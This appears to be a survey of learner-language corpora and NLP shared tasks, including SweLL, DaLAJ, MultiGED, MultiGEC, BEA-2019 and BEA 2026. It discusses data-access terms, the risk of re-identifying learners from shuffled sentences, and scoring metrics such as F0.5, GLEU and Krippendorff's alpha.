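| SweLL | Essays by adult learners of Swedish | Application, for educational purposes and normally only within Europe |
| EFCAMDAT | 1,180,310 texts from an online language school | Registration, for non-commercial research |
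| TOEFL11 | 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English exam | License from the Linguistic Data Consortium |
| ICLE (International Corpus of Learner English) | Essays by university students from many countries | Paid license from UCLouvain in Belgium |
| Cambridge Learner Corpus | Scripts from Cambridge English exams | Closed, except to Cambridge and its partners |
| FCE, a subset of the Cambridge corpus | 1,244 scripts from one exam | Direct download, for non-commercial use |
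| ELLIPSE | About 6,500 texts by learners of English | Public download |

EFCAMDAT is arguably the largest publicly available learner corpus, according to Bannò, Knill and Gales (2025) in *Exploiting the English Vocabulary Profile for L2 word-level vocabulary assessment with LLMs*. The corpus has over a thousand times as many texts as the two SweLL corpora together, and it includes the writers' nationalities. Many of its assignments are fairly impersonal, such as explaining the rules of a game or a homemade remedy for fever, but learners also wrote to pen pals. ELLIPSE comes from schools in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply.

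An owner's motives for restricting a corpus can be hard to tell apart, as the Cambridge corpus shows. Exam scripts contain personal details, so privacy is a real concern. But Cambridge has published the FCE scripts. The English Vocabulary Profile, a public word list based on the corpus, also includes many quotations from learners. About 95 percent of the entries that Bannò and colleagues used have an example from learner writing. Single sentences reveal less than whole scripts, but Cambridge published the FCE scripts whole, so privacy is probably not the only reason it keeps the rest closed. A large collection of exam answers also helps its owner write tests, dictionaries and textbooks that compete with other publishers'.

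Švábenský and colleagues cite a review of educational data which found that software companies with large datasets keep them private to protect their commercial advantage. They also cite a study of requests for research data, in which the most common reasons owners gave for declining were lack of time (29 percent), data that no longer existed (28 percent), and privacy and legal concerns (23 percent).

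Anyone who wants to build a benchmark needs to know whether an owner restricts texts for commercial reasons or to protect learners. An owner with commercial reasons can negotiate to sell a license, release old exams or allow only non-commercial use. A restriction that protects learners calls for changes to the text, the access procedure or what the learners agree to, because payment doesn't make an essay less revealing. SweLL's owners have no product to protect, so they would have little reason to restrict the texts if they could make them reveal much less about their writers.

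## Can learner data be released freely as single sentences?

The owners of SweLL can't put whole essays online, so they have tried publishing single sentences in random order, which should prevent readers from finding the rest of an essay. Volodina and colleagues tried this in 2021 with DaLAJ, a dataset for judging whether a Swedish sentence is acceptable. GLUE's CoLA is the same task for English, but its sentences come from linguistics books, while DaLAJ's errors come from learners.

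Whole paragraphs would have given programs more context, but learners don't divide their texts predictably. Some SweLL essays are a single long paragraph, so publishing paragraphs would have meant publishing some complete essays.

### From one sentence to several pairs

DaLAJ starts from the corrected versions of SweLL's essays:

1. Take a corrected sentence.
2. Put back exactly one of the learner's errors.
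3. Pair the result with the corrected sentence.
4. Repeat this for each error in the learner's original sentence.
5. Put the pairs from all essays in random order, and delete everything about the writers except their first language and the level of their course.

Suppose a learner of English wrote "Last summer we go to beach and made many photos", and a teacher corrected it to "Last summer we went to the beach and took many photos". The three errors give three pairs:

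| Sentence with one error | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|
| Last summer we **go** to the beach and took many photos. | Last summer we went to the beach and took many photos. |
| Last summer we went to **beach** and took many photos. | Last summer we went to the beach and took many photos. |
| Last summer we went to the beach and **made** many photos. | Last summer we went to the beach and took many photos. |

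Each entry also gives the position of the error, its correction and its type. In one entry, a learner wrote "Men pengarna är inte alls" ("But money is not at all"), where "alls" should have been "allt" ("everything"). The entry lists the error type as a wrong word, the writer's first language as Somali and the course level as intermediate.

Version 1.0 has 4,798 pairs and covers only four of SweLL's 35 error types, all about vocabulary or word formation. It would have included only the third pair from the beach sentence. *Exploring Linguistic Acceptability in Swedish Learners' Language*, by Klezl, Mohammed and Volodina, tested the next version in 2022. That version started from all 35 types and turned 6,615 faulty sentences into 26,652 pairs, about four per sentence. This is an advantage of the format, since the corpus has only 502 corrected essays.

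The third version, DaLAJ-GED, came out in 2023 and has 44,654 sentences, about half of them correct. In *DaLAJ-GED*, Volodina, Mohammad and colleagues call the faulty sentences "hybrid" because the errors are real but no learner wrote the sentences in exactly that form.

### What do the scores mean?

| Version and test set | Best model's accuracy | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
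| DaLAJ 1.0 (2021) | 58.3 | about 50 |
| 2022 version, no repeated sentences | 73 | 75.5 |
| 2022 version, same model, balanced test set | 69 | 50 |
| DaLAJ-GED (2023) | 87.7 | 50.8 |

The first result is barely better than guessing. It came from a model that used word representations from a Swedish BERT and learned from all of SweLL's error types. When Volodina and colleagues trained the model on DaLAJ 1.0 alone, it scored 56.6 percent. With 952 test sentences, the margin of error is about three points, so the extra training data may not have helped.

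A program that called every sentence incorrect would have scored higher than the model's 73 percent from 2022, because 1,942 of the 2,573 test sentences contained an error. The model recognized 83 percent of the incorrect sentences but only 39 percent of the correct ones. Its 69 percent on the balanced test set is the better measure of what it had learned.

DaLAJ-GED reported a much larger rise, from 58 to 88 percent. Its best model was a large Swedish BERT fine-tuned on the task, whereas the earlier experiments had trained a small network on top of BERT's fixed output. The error types and the correct sentences had also changed, so the rise doesn't show how much the models improved.

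### What the format costs

DaLAJ pairs every error in a sentence with the same corrected sentence, so the correct half of the data is repetitive. The 2022 version has 26,652 correct sentences, but only 6,615 are distinct, and most of those are repeated. SweLL contained only 1,706 more that the learners had written correctly themselves. The researchers therefore added correct sentences from COCTAILL, a collection of Swedish textbooks for adult learners, and matched them to the learners' levels.

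This may have introduced a shortcut of the kind found in MNLI. If most correct sentences come from textbooks and all incorrect ones from learners, a program can score well by recognizing textbook prose, without finding any errors. DaLAJ-GED has 22,115 correct sentences, and SweLL can supply only about 8,300 different ones, so well over half probably come from textbooks.

The 2022 results may show such an effect. In one test set, every correct sentence was a corrected learner sentence. The model trained with textbook sentences scored 61 percent on that set, while a model of the same design trained without them scored 66 percent. For DaLAJ-GED, Volodina and colleagues report one accuracy per model over the whole test set, so the shortcut could account for part of the 87.7 percent accuracy. Anyone could check this, because each entry includes its source.

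Isolated sentences also lose the context that made them wrong. Klezl and colleagues found "Jag är väldigt bra" ("I am very good") labeled as an error. An annotator who could see the whole essay had corrected the verb, but the sentence is fine by itself, and the model's answer of "correct" counted as a mistake. In another case, a learner wrote "Ni får inte" ("You may not") and the correction changed "may" to "must", which nobody could work out from those three words alone.

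Because codes such as "A-city" had caused errors in the first models, Klezl and colleagues replaced them with real place names, which produced a sentence about a ruin "between Spain and Denmark". Such oddities did not seem to harm the model, though they didn't test this separately. DaLAJ-GED still contains the codes, but its makers provide a list of names and recommend replacing the codes before using the data.

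The largest difference between DaLAJ and real writing is that each DaLAJ sentence has only one error. About 80 percent of the SweLL sentences that Klezl and colleagues counted had at least one error, and those sentences averaged four. A sentence with four errors should be easier to recognize as wrong but is probably harder to correct, because the words around each error may also be wrong. In 2021 Volodina and colleagues planned to test DaLAJ-trained models on learners' original sentences, and a year later Klezl and colleagues still listed this as future work.

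### The acceptability task in SuperLim

DaLAJ-GED is one of 15 tasks in SuperLim, the Swedish counterpart to GLUE and SuperGLUE. Berdicevskis, Bouma and colleagues (2023), in *Superlim*, wanted to avoid GLUE's practice of averaging several unlike metrics, so they score nearly every task with Krippendorff's alpha. It treats the system and the official answers as two annotators and measures how far they agree beyond chance:

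*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the share of examples on which the two disagree, and *D*ₑ is the share on which they would disagree if all their labels were pooled and reassigned at random. The best model is wrong on 12.3 percent of the sentences. Chance disagreement is about 50 percent, so its alpha is 1 − 0.123/0.5, or about 0.75. A program that always answers "incorrect" disagrees on 50.8 percent of the sentences. Because three quarters of the pooled labels are then "incorrect", chance disagreement falls to about 38 percent, and alpha is −0.34. The program's accuracy is 49 percent, but its alpha is well below what random guessing would get.

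A smaller model came within 0.1 points of the best accuracy on this task, although it did much worse on most of the others. Anyone building a Swedish grammar checker would therefore learn more from this task than from the suite's overall ranking, which is why the leaderboard lets users sort by a single task.

These baselines date from 2023 and use models that are small by current standards. A leading language model would probably score higher, but the result would be hard to interpret because SuperLim's test answers are public. Berdicevskis and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the answers in training, and ask teams to document their methods. There is also no human score for comparison.

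Some newer models do poorly. In *bge-m3-swedish-superlim*, the developer oxfrug tested three models that represent a sentence as a list of numbers, and all three scored about 50 percent on a version of DaLAJ. Such models are built to capture meaning, which a wrong verb ending hardly changes.

### MultiGED-2023

MultiGED-2023 was the kind of shared task that Volodina and colleagues had called for. It was a competition in grammatical error detection (GED), marking the wrong words in a text without correcting them. In *MultiGED-2023 shared task at NLP4CALL*, Volodina, Bryant and colleagues (2023) combined six datasets in five languages. Unlike in DaLAJ, they left all of a learner's errors in each sentence.

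They could include SweLL only by shuffling its sentences and removing all information about the writers, including their first language and level, which DaLAJ keeps. They also replaced each code with one of four names, chosen at random each time, so a writer's home country could be Brazil in one sentence and Iraq in another.

The *MultiGED* download page (Volodina, Bryant and colleagues, 2025) describes all the data as randomized, but the 2023 paper mentions shuffling only for Swedish and for REALEC, a corpus of English essays by Russian students. The difference hardly matters for the other corpora, because their texts were already available for download.

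| Dataset | Sentences | Words marked wrong (percent) | Best *F*₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (Falko-MERLIN) | 24,079 | 15.2 | 82.3 |
| Italian (MERLIN) | 7,949 | 14.9 | 82.2 |
| Swedish (SweLL) | 8,553 | 18.7 | 78.2 |
| Czech (GECCC) | 35,453 | 21.0 | 73.4 |
| English (FCE) | 33,243 | 9.6 | 67.4 |
| English (REALEC) | 8,136 | 9.3 | 50.9 |

The EliCoDe team won on every dataset except REALEC. For each dataset, it fine-tuned a separate copy of XLM-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on about 100 languages. On Swedish, it found 66 percent of the wrong words, and 82 percent of the words it flagged were wrong. The runner-up trained one model on all six datasets and did clearly worse on most of them.

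English came last even though researchers have worked on it the most. REALEC had no training set, and its annotators marked errors differently from those of the other datasets. According to EliCoDe's analysis, the FCE test sentences differed more from their training sentences than was the case in any other language. Volodina and colleagues suspect that the German and Italian scores were high because the annotation was consistent. Dataset size seems to have mattered less, since Italian had the smallest training set and nearly the best score.

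The organizers also looked briefly at the Swedish errors that every system missed. Most were unidiomatic word choices, verb tenses that didn't match, or wrong prepositions. Only a few required more than one sentence of context, so shuffling probably did little harm to this task.

The competition had modest success in attracting researchers. Six teams entered, although the same researchers built two of the systems. All six tried the Swedish data, and no other dataset drew as many. BEA-2019 had drawn 21 teams to its main track even though it required forms. The difference suggests that paperwork is not the main thing keeping technologists away from Swedish learner texts, though the two competitions aren't closely comparable, because BEA-2019 was about correcting English, which already had an established research community. For SweLL's owners, six attempts at a problem with no comparable earlier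 results were still a gain.

### Could someone put the essays back together?

Volodina and Mohammed write in *DaLAJ-GED-SuperLim 2.0*, the documentation for DaLAJ-GED, that putting the sentences in random order without information about the writers removes the risk of re-identification, so anyone may share the data freely. They cite no test of this. They also write that the dataset keeps each writer's first language and level, so it does contain information about the writers.

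Those two facts narrow the search considerably. The 502 essays represent 81 first languages in 117 combinations, since some writers have more than one, so each combination has about four essays on average. Each essay has about 17 sentences. If someone picks two SweLL sentences at random, the chance that they come from the same essay is about 0.2 percent. If the person picks them from a combination with four essays, the chance is about 24 percent, even without reading them. It is lower for speakers of common languages and higher for speakers of rare ones. If only one essay has a given combination, filtering by language collects all its sentences.

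The course level narrows the search further. Only 45 of the essays are from intermediate courses, and the sentence about money must come from one of them. Because its writer speaks Somali, there are probably very few essays it could come from.

The remaining sentences could be sorted by topic and style. SweLL's assignments include "Describe your lodging" and "My first love", and most sentences from one would look out of place in the other. Learners also repeat their mistakes, and DaLAJ lists every mistake with its correction. The owners meant to leave out headings, but some remain. One sentence in the 2022 version begins with the number of the writing task, a date in April 2018 and the essay's title. A current language model could probably do much of this sorting, and words like "therefore" and "she" would help it restore the order of the sentences.

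Having only one error per sentence doesn't hide the learner's wording either. The three beach sentences share a corrected version, so anyone can put all three errors back and recover what the learner wrote. Matching the result with the same sentence in MultiGED, whose data came from the same essays, would restore the first language and level that MultiGED's organizers had removed.

The papers and documentation for DaLAJ, DaLAJ-GED and MultiGED don't report any attempt to regroup the sentences into essays, so the actual risk is unknown. SweLL's owners could measure it fairly easily because they know which sentences belong together. They could ask a few researchers to sort the sentences in the public files by essay, count how many pairs of sentences the researchers group correctly, and then test whether the regrouped essays help anyone recognize a writer.

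Scrambling offers some protection. To a stranger, the pseudonymized file is thousands of unremarkable sentences about apartments and holidays. An acquaintance is a greater risk. In the earlier example of the former bus driver, a classmate might recognize one sentence about the bus, filter for Somali and the right level, and find a few dozen other sentences, perhaps including some about an illness or a divorce. Random order also can't protect a writer whom a single sentence identifies.

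The risk matters more because DaLAJ-GED's license, CC BY 4.0, lets anyone use the sentences for any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they credit the source. The learners consented to much narrower uses. The owners can reconcile the license with that consent only if the sentences no longer count as personal data, which depends on how hard it is to identify the writers.

SweLL's owners could lower the risk by removing the writer's first language and level from the open file and offering them only to researchers who apply. This wouldn't change the benchmark, because SuperLim's official task is to label a sentence as correct or incorrect, and it uses neither detail. Copies of the present file would remain in circulation, but the change would lower the risk in new versions and other corpora. Researchers studying the influence of particular languages could still get broad groups,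 as in the Czech corpus, whose basic data give only the family of a writer's first language.

An owner could also publish no learner sentences and instead insert realistic errors into harmless ones. For the Danish test in *DaLA*, Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025) studied the most common errors in written Danish and wrote 14 functions that insert such errors into correct sentences. One MultiGED team trained its system only on artificial data, using 200 million sentences with errors distributed roughly as in SweLL. On Swedish, the system was as precise as the winner's but found only 27 percent of the wrong words, while the winner's found 66 percent. Artificial errors can evidently replace some of the training data, but researchers still need real learners' sentences to find out what such a system misses.

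## What happened when whole learner essays were shared under terms of use?

Owners can also share whole essays and limit what people do with them. Two competitions in grammatical error correction took this approach. BEA-2019 attracted 24 teams. MultiGEC-2025 received about 40 requests for its data, but only four teams submitted results.

### BEA-2019's essays and hidden corrections

*The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019) describes a test set of 350 essays, 300 from users of the Write & Improve website and 50 from native English-speaking students. Bryant and colleagues mixed the essays to hide each writer's level but kept each essay's sentences in order, so anyone who downloaded the test file could read whole texts.

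The reference corrections of these essays are still secret. Annotators corrected the test set five times because a faulty sentence often has several good corrections. The scoring program compares a system's output with whichever version fits it best. Nobody had to register in advance, according to LINGUIST List's *Call for Participation* (2019), but CodaLab's *BEA 2019 Shared Task* (2019) limited each team to two submissions during the test.

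Teams could enter three tracks, which differed in the corrected learner texts they allowed:

| Track | Corrected learner texts allowed | Teams | Best *F*₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Four named collections | 21 | 69.47 |
| Unrestricted | Any, including private data | 7 | 66.78 |
| Low-resource | 350 texts | 9 | 64.24 |

The unrestricted track has a lower top score than the restricted one because the two leading teams didn't enter it. Adding data raised the scores of teams that entered both tracks by 0.9 to 5.2 points. The two leading teams had made up for the shortage of learner texts with artificial errors, and the winner had trained on 100 million artificial sentences.

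The data owners learned less from the competition than one might expect from 24 teams. Only 14 published a paper about their system, and another four sent short descriptions by email.

### Who still uses the BEA-2019 essays?

Researchers were still using the hidden corrections more than seven years later. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tested six commercial models on them through Codabench. Its main finding, stated in the title, suggests that more surrounding text helps a model leave correct passages alone. This is a reason to share whole essays rather than single sentences.

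*Incentives Of EdTech* (Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 204 papers from 2024 and 2025 on language technology for education. The three most used public datasets included both the BEA-2019 data and the 50 essays from Singapore that BEA-2019 was meant to improve on, so the new test has not replaced the old one.

The review also gives some idea of whether a request form discourages reuse. Its percentages imply the following numbers of datasets:

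| Access | Datasets | Times used | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | about 210 | 373 | 1.8 |
| On request or paid | about 21 | 33 | 1.6 |
| Private | about 53 | 54 | 1.0 |

The three favorites account for about 48 of the 373 public uses. Without them, the average for public datasets is also 1.6. So among datasets that researchers use at all, those behind a form are reused about as often as ordinary public ones. But the review includes only datasets that someone used, so it misses any whose form deterred everyone.

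### MultiGEC's seventeen collections

MultiGEC-2025 extended the task to twelve European languages: four Germanic (English, German, Icelandic and Swedish), four Slavic (Czech, Russian, Slovene and Ukrainian), and Estonian, Greek, Italian and Latvian. *Towards better language representation in Natural Language Processing* (Masciolini, Caines and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which eight organizers compiled with 29 data providers. Its 17 subcorpora contain 32,420 texts, and fewer than half of these, 14,063, are in subcorpora written only by second-language learners. The other texts include essays by native schoolchildren and Czech discussions from Facebook.

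The Swedish part consists of the 502 corrected essays from SweLL. Sharing whole essays was a large change for SweLL's owners, who had allowed only shuffled sentences in MultiGED-2023. The organizers removed the error tags and all information about the writers, including age and first language, and gave each essay an identification number.

The essays can still be personal, even though SweLL's annotators pseudonymized them. Masciolini and colleagues print one Swedish excerpt whose writer lives with a mother, her husband and a little brother, about ten minutes from the subway, and used to live with a grandmother in another country.

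### What users have to accept

Språkbanken Text, the research unit in Gothenburg that distributes the dataset, sets these main conditions:

- Access is personal, so each user has to apply individually.
- Users may work with the data only for scientific or research purposes.
- They may not try to identify the writers.
- They may not pass on any part of the data.
- They may not feed the data to "proprietary machine learning models that retain data for model training".
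- They must cite the papers about the source corpora.

The organizers describe the rule about models differently elsewhere. *The MultiGEC-2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction at NLP4CALL* (Masciolini, Caines and colleagues, 2025), their report on the competition, says the guidelines "explicitly prohibited entering the data into commercial LLMs" (large language models). The paper about the dataset mentions restrictions on "proprietary API-based models", which run on the provider's computers and which users reach over the internet.

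The difference matters for a paid service that promises not to train on its customers' data. The terms of use seem to allow such a service, but the competition report describes a ban. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the competition's rules could have been stricter than the dataset's current terms.

Even the narrower wording doesn't make clear whether users may fine-tune a provider's model on MultiGEC essays. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the BEA-2019 training essays, which raised its *F*₀.₅ by 22 points on that competition's development set. In fine-tuning like this, the provider trains a copy of its model on the essays, even if nobody else can use that copy. A MultiGEC user who wanted to do the same would have to ask the organizers whether this counts as retaining data for training.

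### How much do the terms protect?

Each subcorpus also keeps the license of its source. If that license is more permissive than MultiGEC's terms, it takes precedence, as Masciolini and colleagues explain in a footnote.

| License of the source corpus | Subcorpora | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons, commercial use allowed | 13, in nine languages | 25,256 |
| Creative Commons, non-commercial | Slovene | 109 |
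| Academic use | Estonian school exams | 1,503 |
| Restricted, no redistribution | Swedish (SweLL) | 502 |
| Separate license from the English corpus's site | English (Write & Improve) | 5,050 |

The source license already permits commercial use and redistribution for 78 percent of the texts, so the terms mainly protect the remaining 22 percent, including SweLL. SweLL's owners know who has the essays, but not who has downloaded DaLAJ, which is openly available. They still depend on users of the essays to keep their promises.

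Users get the test essays but not the reference corrections. Masciolini and colleagues explain that some owners wanted to keep the corrections private and that publishing them would make contamination more likely. But researchers could already get every subcorpus separately before the competition, and the organizers reused a source's published test set where one existed. A team could therefore probably have looked up the answers for some languages, as with five of GLUE's nine tasks.

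### Scoring a corrected letter

MultiGEC had one track for minimal corrections, which change only what is wrong, and one for fluent rewriting. In an English letter to someone who is ill, a learner wrote "I wish you will well soon". The minimal correction is "I hope you will be well soon", and a more fluent version is "I hope you will get better soon".

The minimal track used *F*₀.₅, the score from BEA-2019, which favors precision because the organizers consider a wrong correction worse for a learner than a missed error.

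In the organizers' worked example, the human reference makes four changes to the letter. It adds a comma after "pain", removes "the" from "in the bed", replaces "wish" with "hope" and adds the missing "be". A hypothetical system removes "the" and adds "be" but misses the other two errors. It also changes "relief" to "some relief", which counts as wrong because it is not in the reference.

Two of the system's three changes are right, so precision is 2/3. It made two of the four changes in the reference, so recall is 1/2. The score is

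*F*₀.₅ = (1.25 × 2/3 × 1/2) / (0.25 × 2/3 + 1/2) = 0.625.

The figure in the competition report shows 0.16 instead. That must be an error, because an *F*-score always lies between precision and recall. Swapping the two values, to give a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 2/3, would lower the score to about 0.53.

"You got some relief" is no worse than "You got relief", yet the system loses points for it. If a second human correction had included "some", the system would have had three right changes, no wrong ones and two missed, for a score of 0.88. BEA-2019 reduced this problem with its five sets of corrections. In MultiGEC, nine of the 17 subcorpora, including the Swedish one, had only one set, so scores on them depend heavily on one person's choices.

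### Why could a computer score only one metric?

The organizers calculated three metrics for both tracks, but the competition website could produce only one of them automatically.

| Metric | What it rewards | Needs a human correction? | Automatic on CodaLab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F*₀.₅, from ERRANT | Exactly the changes in the reference | Yes | No, installation problems |
| GLEU | Short word sequences that the reference has and the original lacks | Yes | Yes |
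| Scribendi score | Text that a language model finds more predictable | No | No, too much computing |

GLEU also penalizes a system for keeping word sequences that the human corrector changed. The Scribendi score, which decided the fluency track, works without a reference. It uses a language model to calculate the perplexity of the original and corrected texts. Perplexity is lower for more predictable text. A correction gets 1 if it lowers the perplexity without changing the text too much, 0 if it leaves the text unchanged, and −1 if it raises the perplexity or changes the text too much. In the letter, perplexity drops from 33.0 to 25.75, so the system gets 1.

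The organizers applied this score to whole essays, so a system that fixed one error in an essay could get the same point as one that fixed twenty. They calculated perplexity with Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, which was too demanding to run on CodaLab. ERRANT needs less computing power, but it was made for English, so the organizers had to adapt it to eleven other languages.

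The organizers calculated two of the three metrics themselves, so teams got immediate feedback only from GLEU. The organizers published their scoring programs, but outsiders can't calculate *F*₀.₅ or GLEU for the test essays without the hidden corrections. GLEU scoring on CodaLab ended when the platform closed in January 2026. The organizers had been considering a move to another platform. Without one, researchers can only report results on the development essays, whose corrections are available, or ask the organizers for help.

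### From forty requests to four teams

Three of the four teams submitted corrections in all twelve languages, and the fourth worked only on Ukrainian. Only two teams entered the fluency track, and one of them submitted the same output as in the minimal track. UAM-CSI won both tracks with a fine-tuned Gemma 2. The Scribendi score also used Gemma 2, which might have favored UAM-CSI, but the team led on the other metrics too.

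In the minimal track, it was the only team that consistently beat the organizers' baseline, a Llama model with eight billion parameters prompted with instructions and one example. The second-best team beat this baseline on *F*₀.₅ in only seven languages. The organizers read a few outputs in five languages and thought the ranking was fair.

About 40 people or groups had requested the data during the competition, and there were 20 registrations on CodaLab. Masciolini and colleagues call the contrast with four submissions striking and suggest several causes:

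| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Short schedule | Teams had 23 days to develop their systems, compared with 59 in BEA-2019. | They had 16 days to submit results, compared with four in BEA-2019. |
| Ban on commercial models | Many researchers now work with such models. | Applicants had to accept the terms before they got the data, and the winner used an open model. |
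| Strong baseline | Most teams struggled to beat it. | Nobody had to beat it to enter, and low scores can still make a useful paper. |
| Separate downloads | The English and Russian data required another sign-up. | A team could work on one language and skip both. |

Of these, the schedule seems most likely to have made people give up after they had the data. The organizers also published the scoring details only when the test phase opened, which left teams less time to prepare. The ban and the downloads probably did more to keep people from applying, and the figure of 40 doesn't include those people.

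Still, the data can't show how much each of the four conditions contributed to the dropouts, because all four applied to everyone at once and the report mentions no survey of the people who dropped out. BEA-2019 is as poor a comparison here as it was for MultiGED-2023, and it took place before large language models changed the field. Nobody knows how many people downloaded the BEA-2019 data and then gave up.

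The drop may also be smaller than it looks. Because access is granted to individuals, a team of five could account for five of the 40 requests. Some applicants may have wanted the essays for other research, as did more than ten people who applied after the competition had ended. The organizers could ask the applicants whether they had planned to compete and, if so, why they stopped.

MultiGEC has had some use since then. Språkbanken Text lists seven other publications that refer to it, on subjects such as Estonian error correction and verb placement in learner German. At least four have an organizer or data provider among their authors. So the dataset has been useful to the people who built it, but there is less evidence so far that it has attracted newcomers.

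### Pooling corpora that are already open

UniversalCEFR avoids negotiations over restricted data by collecting openly available texts. It combines 505,807 texts from 26 corpora in 13 languages and labels them with levels from the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native speakers. Some of the texts are reading material rather than learners' own writing.

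More data doesn't make the corpora comparable. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used 6,049 learner essays from nine of the collection's datasets. They trained simple programs to predict an essay's level from a language model's internal representation of the text. They then measured how well the predictions agreed with the official levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

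When the training and test essays came from the same mix of corpora, the programs averaged 0.587. When the researchers left one corpus out of training and tested on it, the average fell to 0.379. That was only 0.043 higher than the score of a program that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words.

The programs had probably learned to recognize the corpora. Of the 806 Italian essays, for example, 775 are at level A2 or B1, so a program that recognizes Italian can guess the level fairly well without judging the writing. Anyone who builds a benchmark from pooled learner texts should therefore keep some whole corpora for testing. MultiGEC reduced a similar problem by reporting results for each language separately.

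The 1,033 German essays in MultiGEC come from a corpus called MERLIN, which is also in UniversalCEFR. Anyone can download MERLIN from Hugging Face, so MultiGEC's application form doesn't limit who can read these essays.

### A competition for research proposals

Oxford University Press used a competition to choose who could use its exam data. *Join the Oxford Test of English Learner Corpora Research Competition* (Senel, 2026) invited master's students in linguistics, corpus linguistics or language assessment to propose a study based on real answers from the Oxford Test of English. Applicants had until 31 May 2026 to explain their aims, research questions and planned use of the data. The competition offered free access to the corpora, and the winner would receive an iPad and have their research published on an Oxford website.

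The owner can judge each project before it starts, which suits close study of a few essays. But the projects have no common task or score, so their results won't show which error-correction method works best. The eligibility rules also exclude most language technologists.

### Publishing the difficulty of words

The organizers of the BEA 2026 vocabulary task used learner data without releasing any essays. Teams had to predict how hard an English word is for speakers of Spanish, German or Mandarin. The British Council's *BEA 2026 Shared Task* calls the task the workshop's first language-learning challenge since the 2019 competition.

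In one test item, a Spanish speaker sees a sentence about living in a big house with three bedrooms, the word "casa" and the letter "h", and has to complete "house". The British Council collected about 3.3 million answers to such items from more than 100,000 learners. It then used Rasch models, which estimate the learners' ability and the words' difficulty together. In a standard model of this kind, the probability of a right answer is

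*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *e*))),

where *a* is the learner's ability and *e* is how easy the word is. *Sakura at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026) gives "house" a score of 3.07 for Spanish speakers, with higher scores for easier words. If the published scores follow the standard form, a learner of average ability (*a* = 0) has about a 96 percent chance of getting it right.

The training and development data contain 6,768 words for each of the three languages, and anyone may use them for non-commercial purposes. Each score summarizes many people's answers, so there is no essay that a classmate could trace to its writer. *Sakura at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* found that the scores partly reflect how hard a word is to spell and which translation or example sentence the test used. Researchers would need the individual answers to study these effects properly, but outsiders see only the scores.

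Kochmar, Alhafni and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 21st Workshop on Innovative Use of NLP* that the task attracted 23 teams. That is almost as many as BEA-2019 and nearly six times as many as MultiGEC. Easy access may have helped, but the task was also much simpler to enter, since a system only had to produce one number per word. Difficulty scores can't replace essays in error correction because a system needs sentences to correct.

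A second BEA 2026 task, DIPF's *BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring for German* (2026), did use learners' writing. Teams scored German pupils' short answers to science questions according to written marking rules. Such answers usually reveal little about their writers. Anyone could register and use any method, including large language models.

The winning team came from a research institute in Tübingen. IWM's *AI grades student answers* (2026) credits the team's success to a specialized approach rather than a general AI application. According to Gombert, Sun and colleagues' *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring* (2026), the team fine-tuned Qwen models, which are available for download. Like the MultiGEC winner's model, these can run on researchers' own computers, without sending pupils' answers to a commercial provider.

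A ban on commercial models may still hold teams back more now than it did in 2024. In the vocabulary task, Xiaobin Chen built three entries with AI coding agents, one of which worked on its own for 24 hours. The version that Chen and the AI developed together did best. Such agents can make a short schedule much easier to meet, but under MultiGEC's competition rules, a team could not give the essays to agents that run on a commercial model.

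## Can systems be tested on data that cannot be handed out?

MultiGEC's organizers gave whole essays to approved applicants who agreed to the terms. A data owner who wants more control can vet applicants more thoroughly, or keep the essays and run other people's systems on them. Medical researchers have experience with both, because hospital notes are at least as sensitive as learner essays.

### Hospital notes under contract

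In 2006 a series of American competitions called i2b2, renamed n2c2 in 2018, began giving teams hospital notes to analyze. A system might have to list a patient's drugs or decide whether the patient smokes. The hospitals first remove names and other identifying details to the standard set by HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy. n2c2's *Data Sets* lists 889 discharge summaries for the first competition and 1,304 records of 296 patients for the one in 2014.

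Each user has to apply separately. Partners HealthCare's *Data Use and Confidentiality Agreement* covers notes from a hospital group in Massachusetts and asks for more than MultiGEC's terms do. Users must:

- describe a specific research purpose, which Partners may reject, and use the notes for nothing else
- not try to identify patients
- not show the notes to anyone outside the approved team, including subcontractors
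- report any unauthorized use immediately
- destroy all copies when the project ends

Partners can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. It knows who has the notes and can sue a user, but it can't easily check that a user has deleted them.

Vetted access also helped the organizers get test answers. In 2009 they held out 547 summaries. Because the teams were allowed to read the summaries, they could annotate 251 of them together after submitting their results. The owner of a learner corpus could get missing corrections the same way, though people who build language technology aren't necessarily good at correcting Swedish.

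*The 7th Clinical Natural Language Processing Workshop* explains that other researchers normally get the clinical notes used in a competition a year after it ends. Harvard Medical School, which now looks after the data, says they have led to hundreds of articles. But ethics rules restricted 1,000 psychiatric notes from 2016 to the original competition, so nobody outside it can test a newer system on them.

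### A current competition on hospital notes

ArchEHR-QA (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) is a competition in answering patients' questions about a hospital stay. Each of its 167 cases combines a question from a public health forum with part of a real note from MIMIC, a database of hospital patients. In one case, someone with kidney disease asks whether a heart examination, an "invasive, risky procedure", was necessary.

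The 2026 competition had four subtasks. Systems had to turn the question into a short clinical one, find the sentences in the note that answer it, write an answer of up to 75 words, and match each sentence of a clinician's answer to its evidence in the note. According to the ArchEHR-QA call for participation, the organizers released the test data in stages. They had to do this because the data for later subtasks include the clinical question and the clinician's answer, which are solutions to earlier subtasks.

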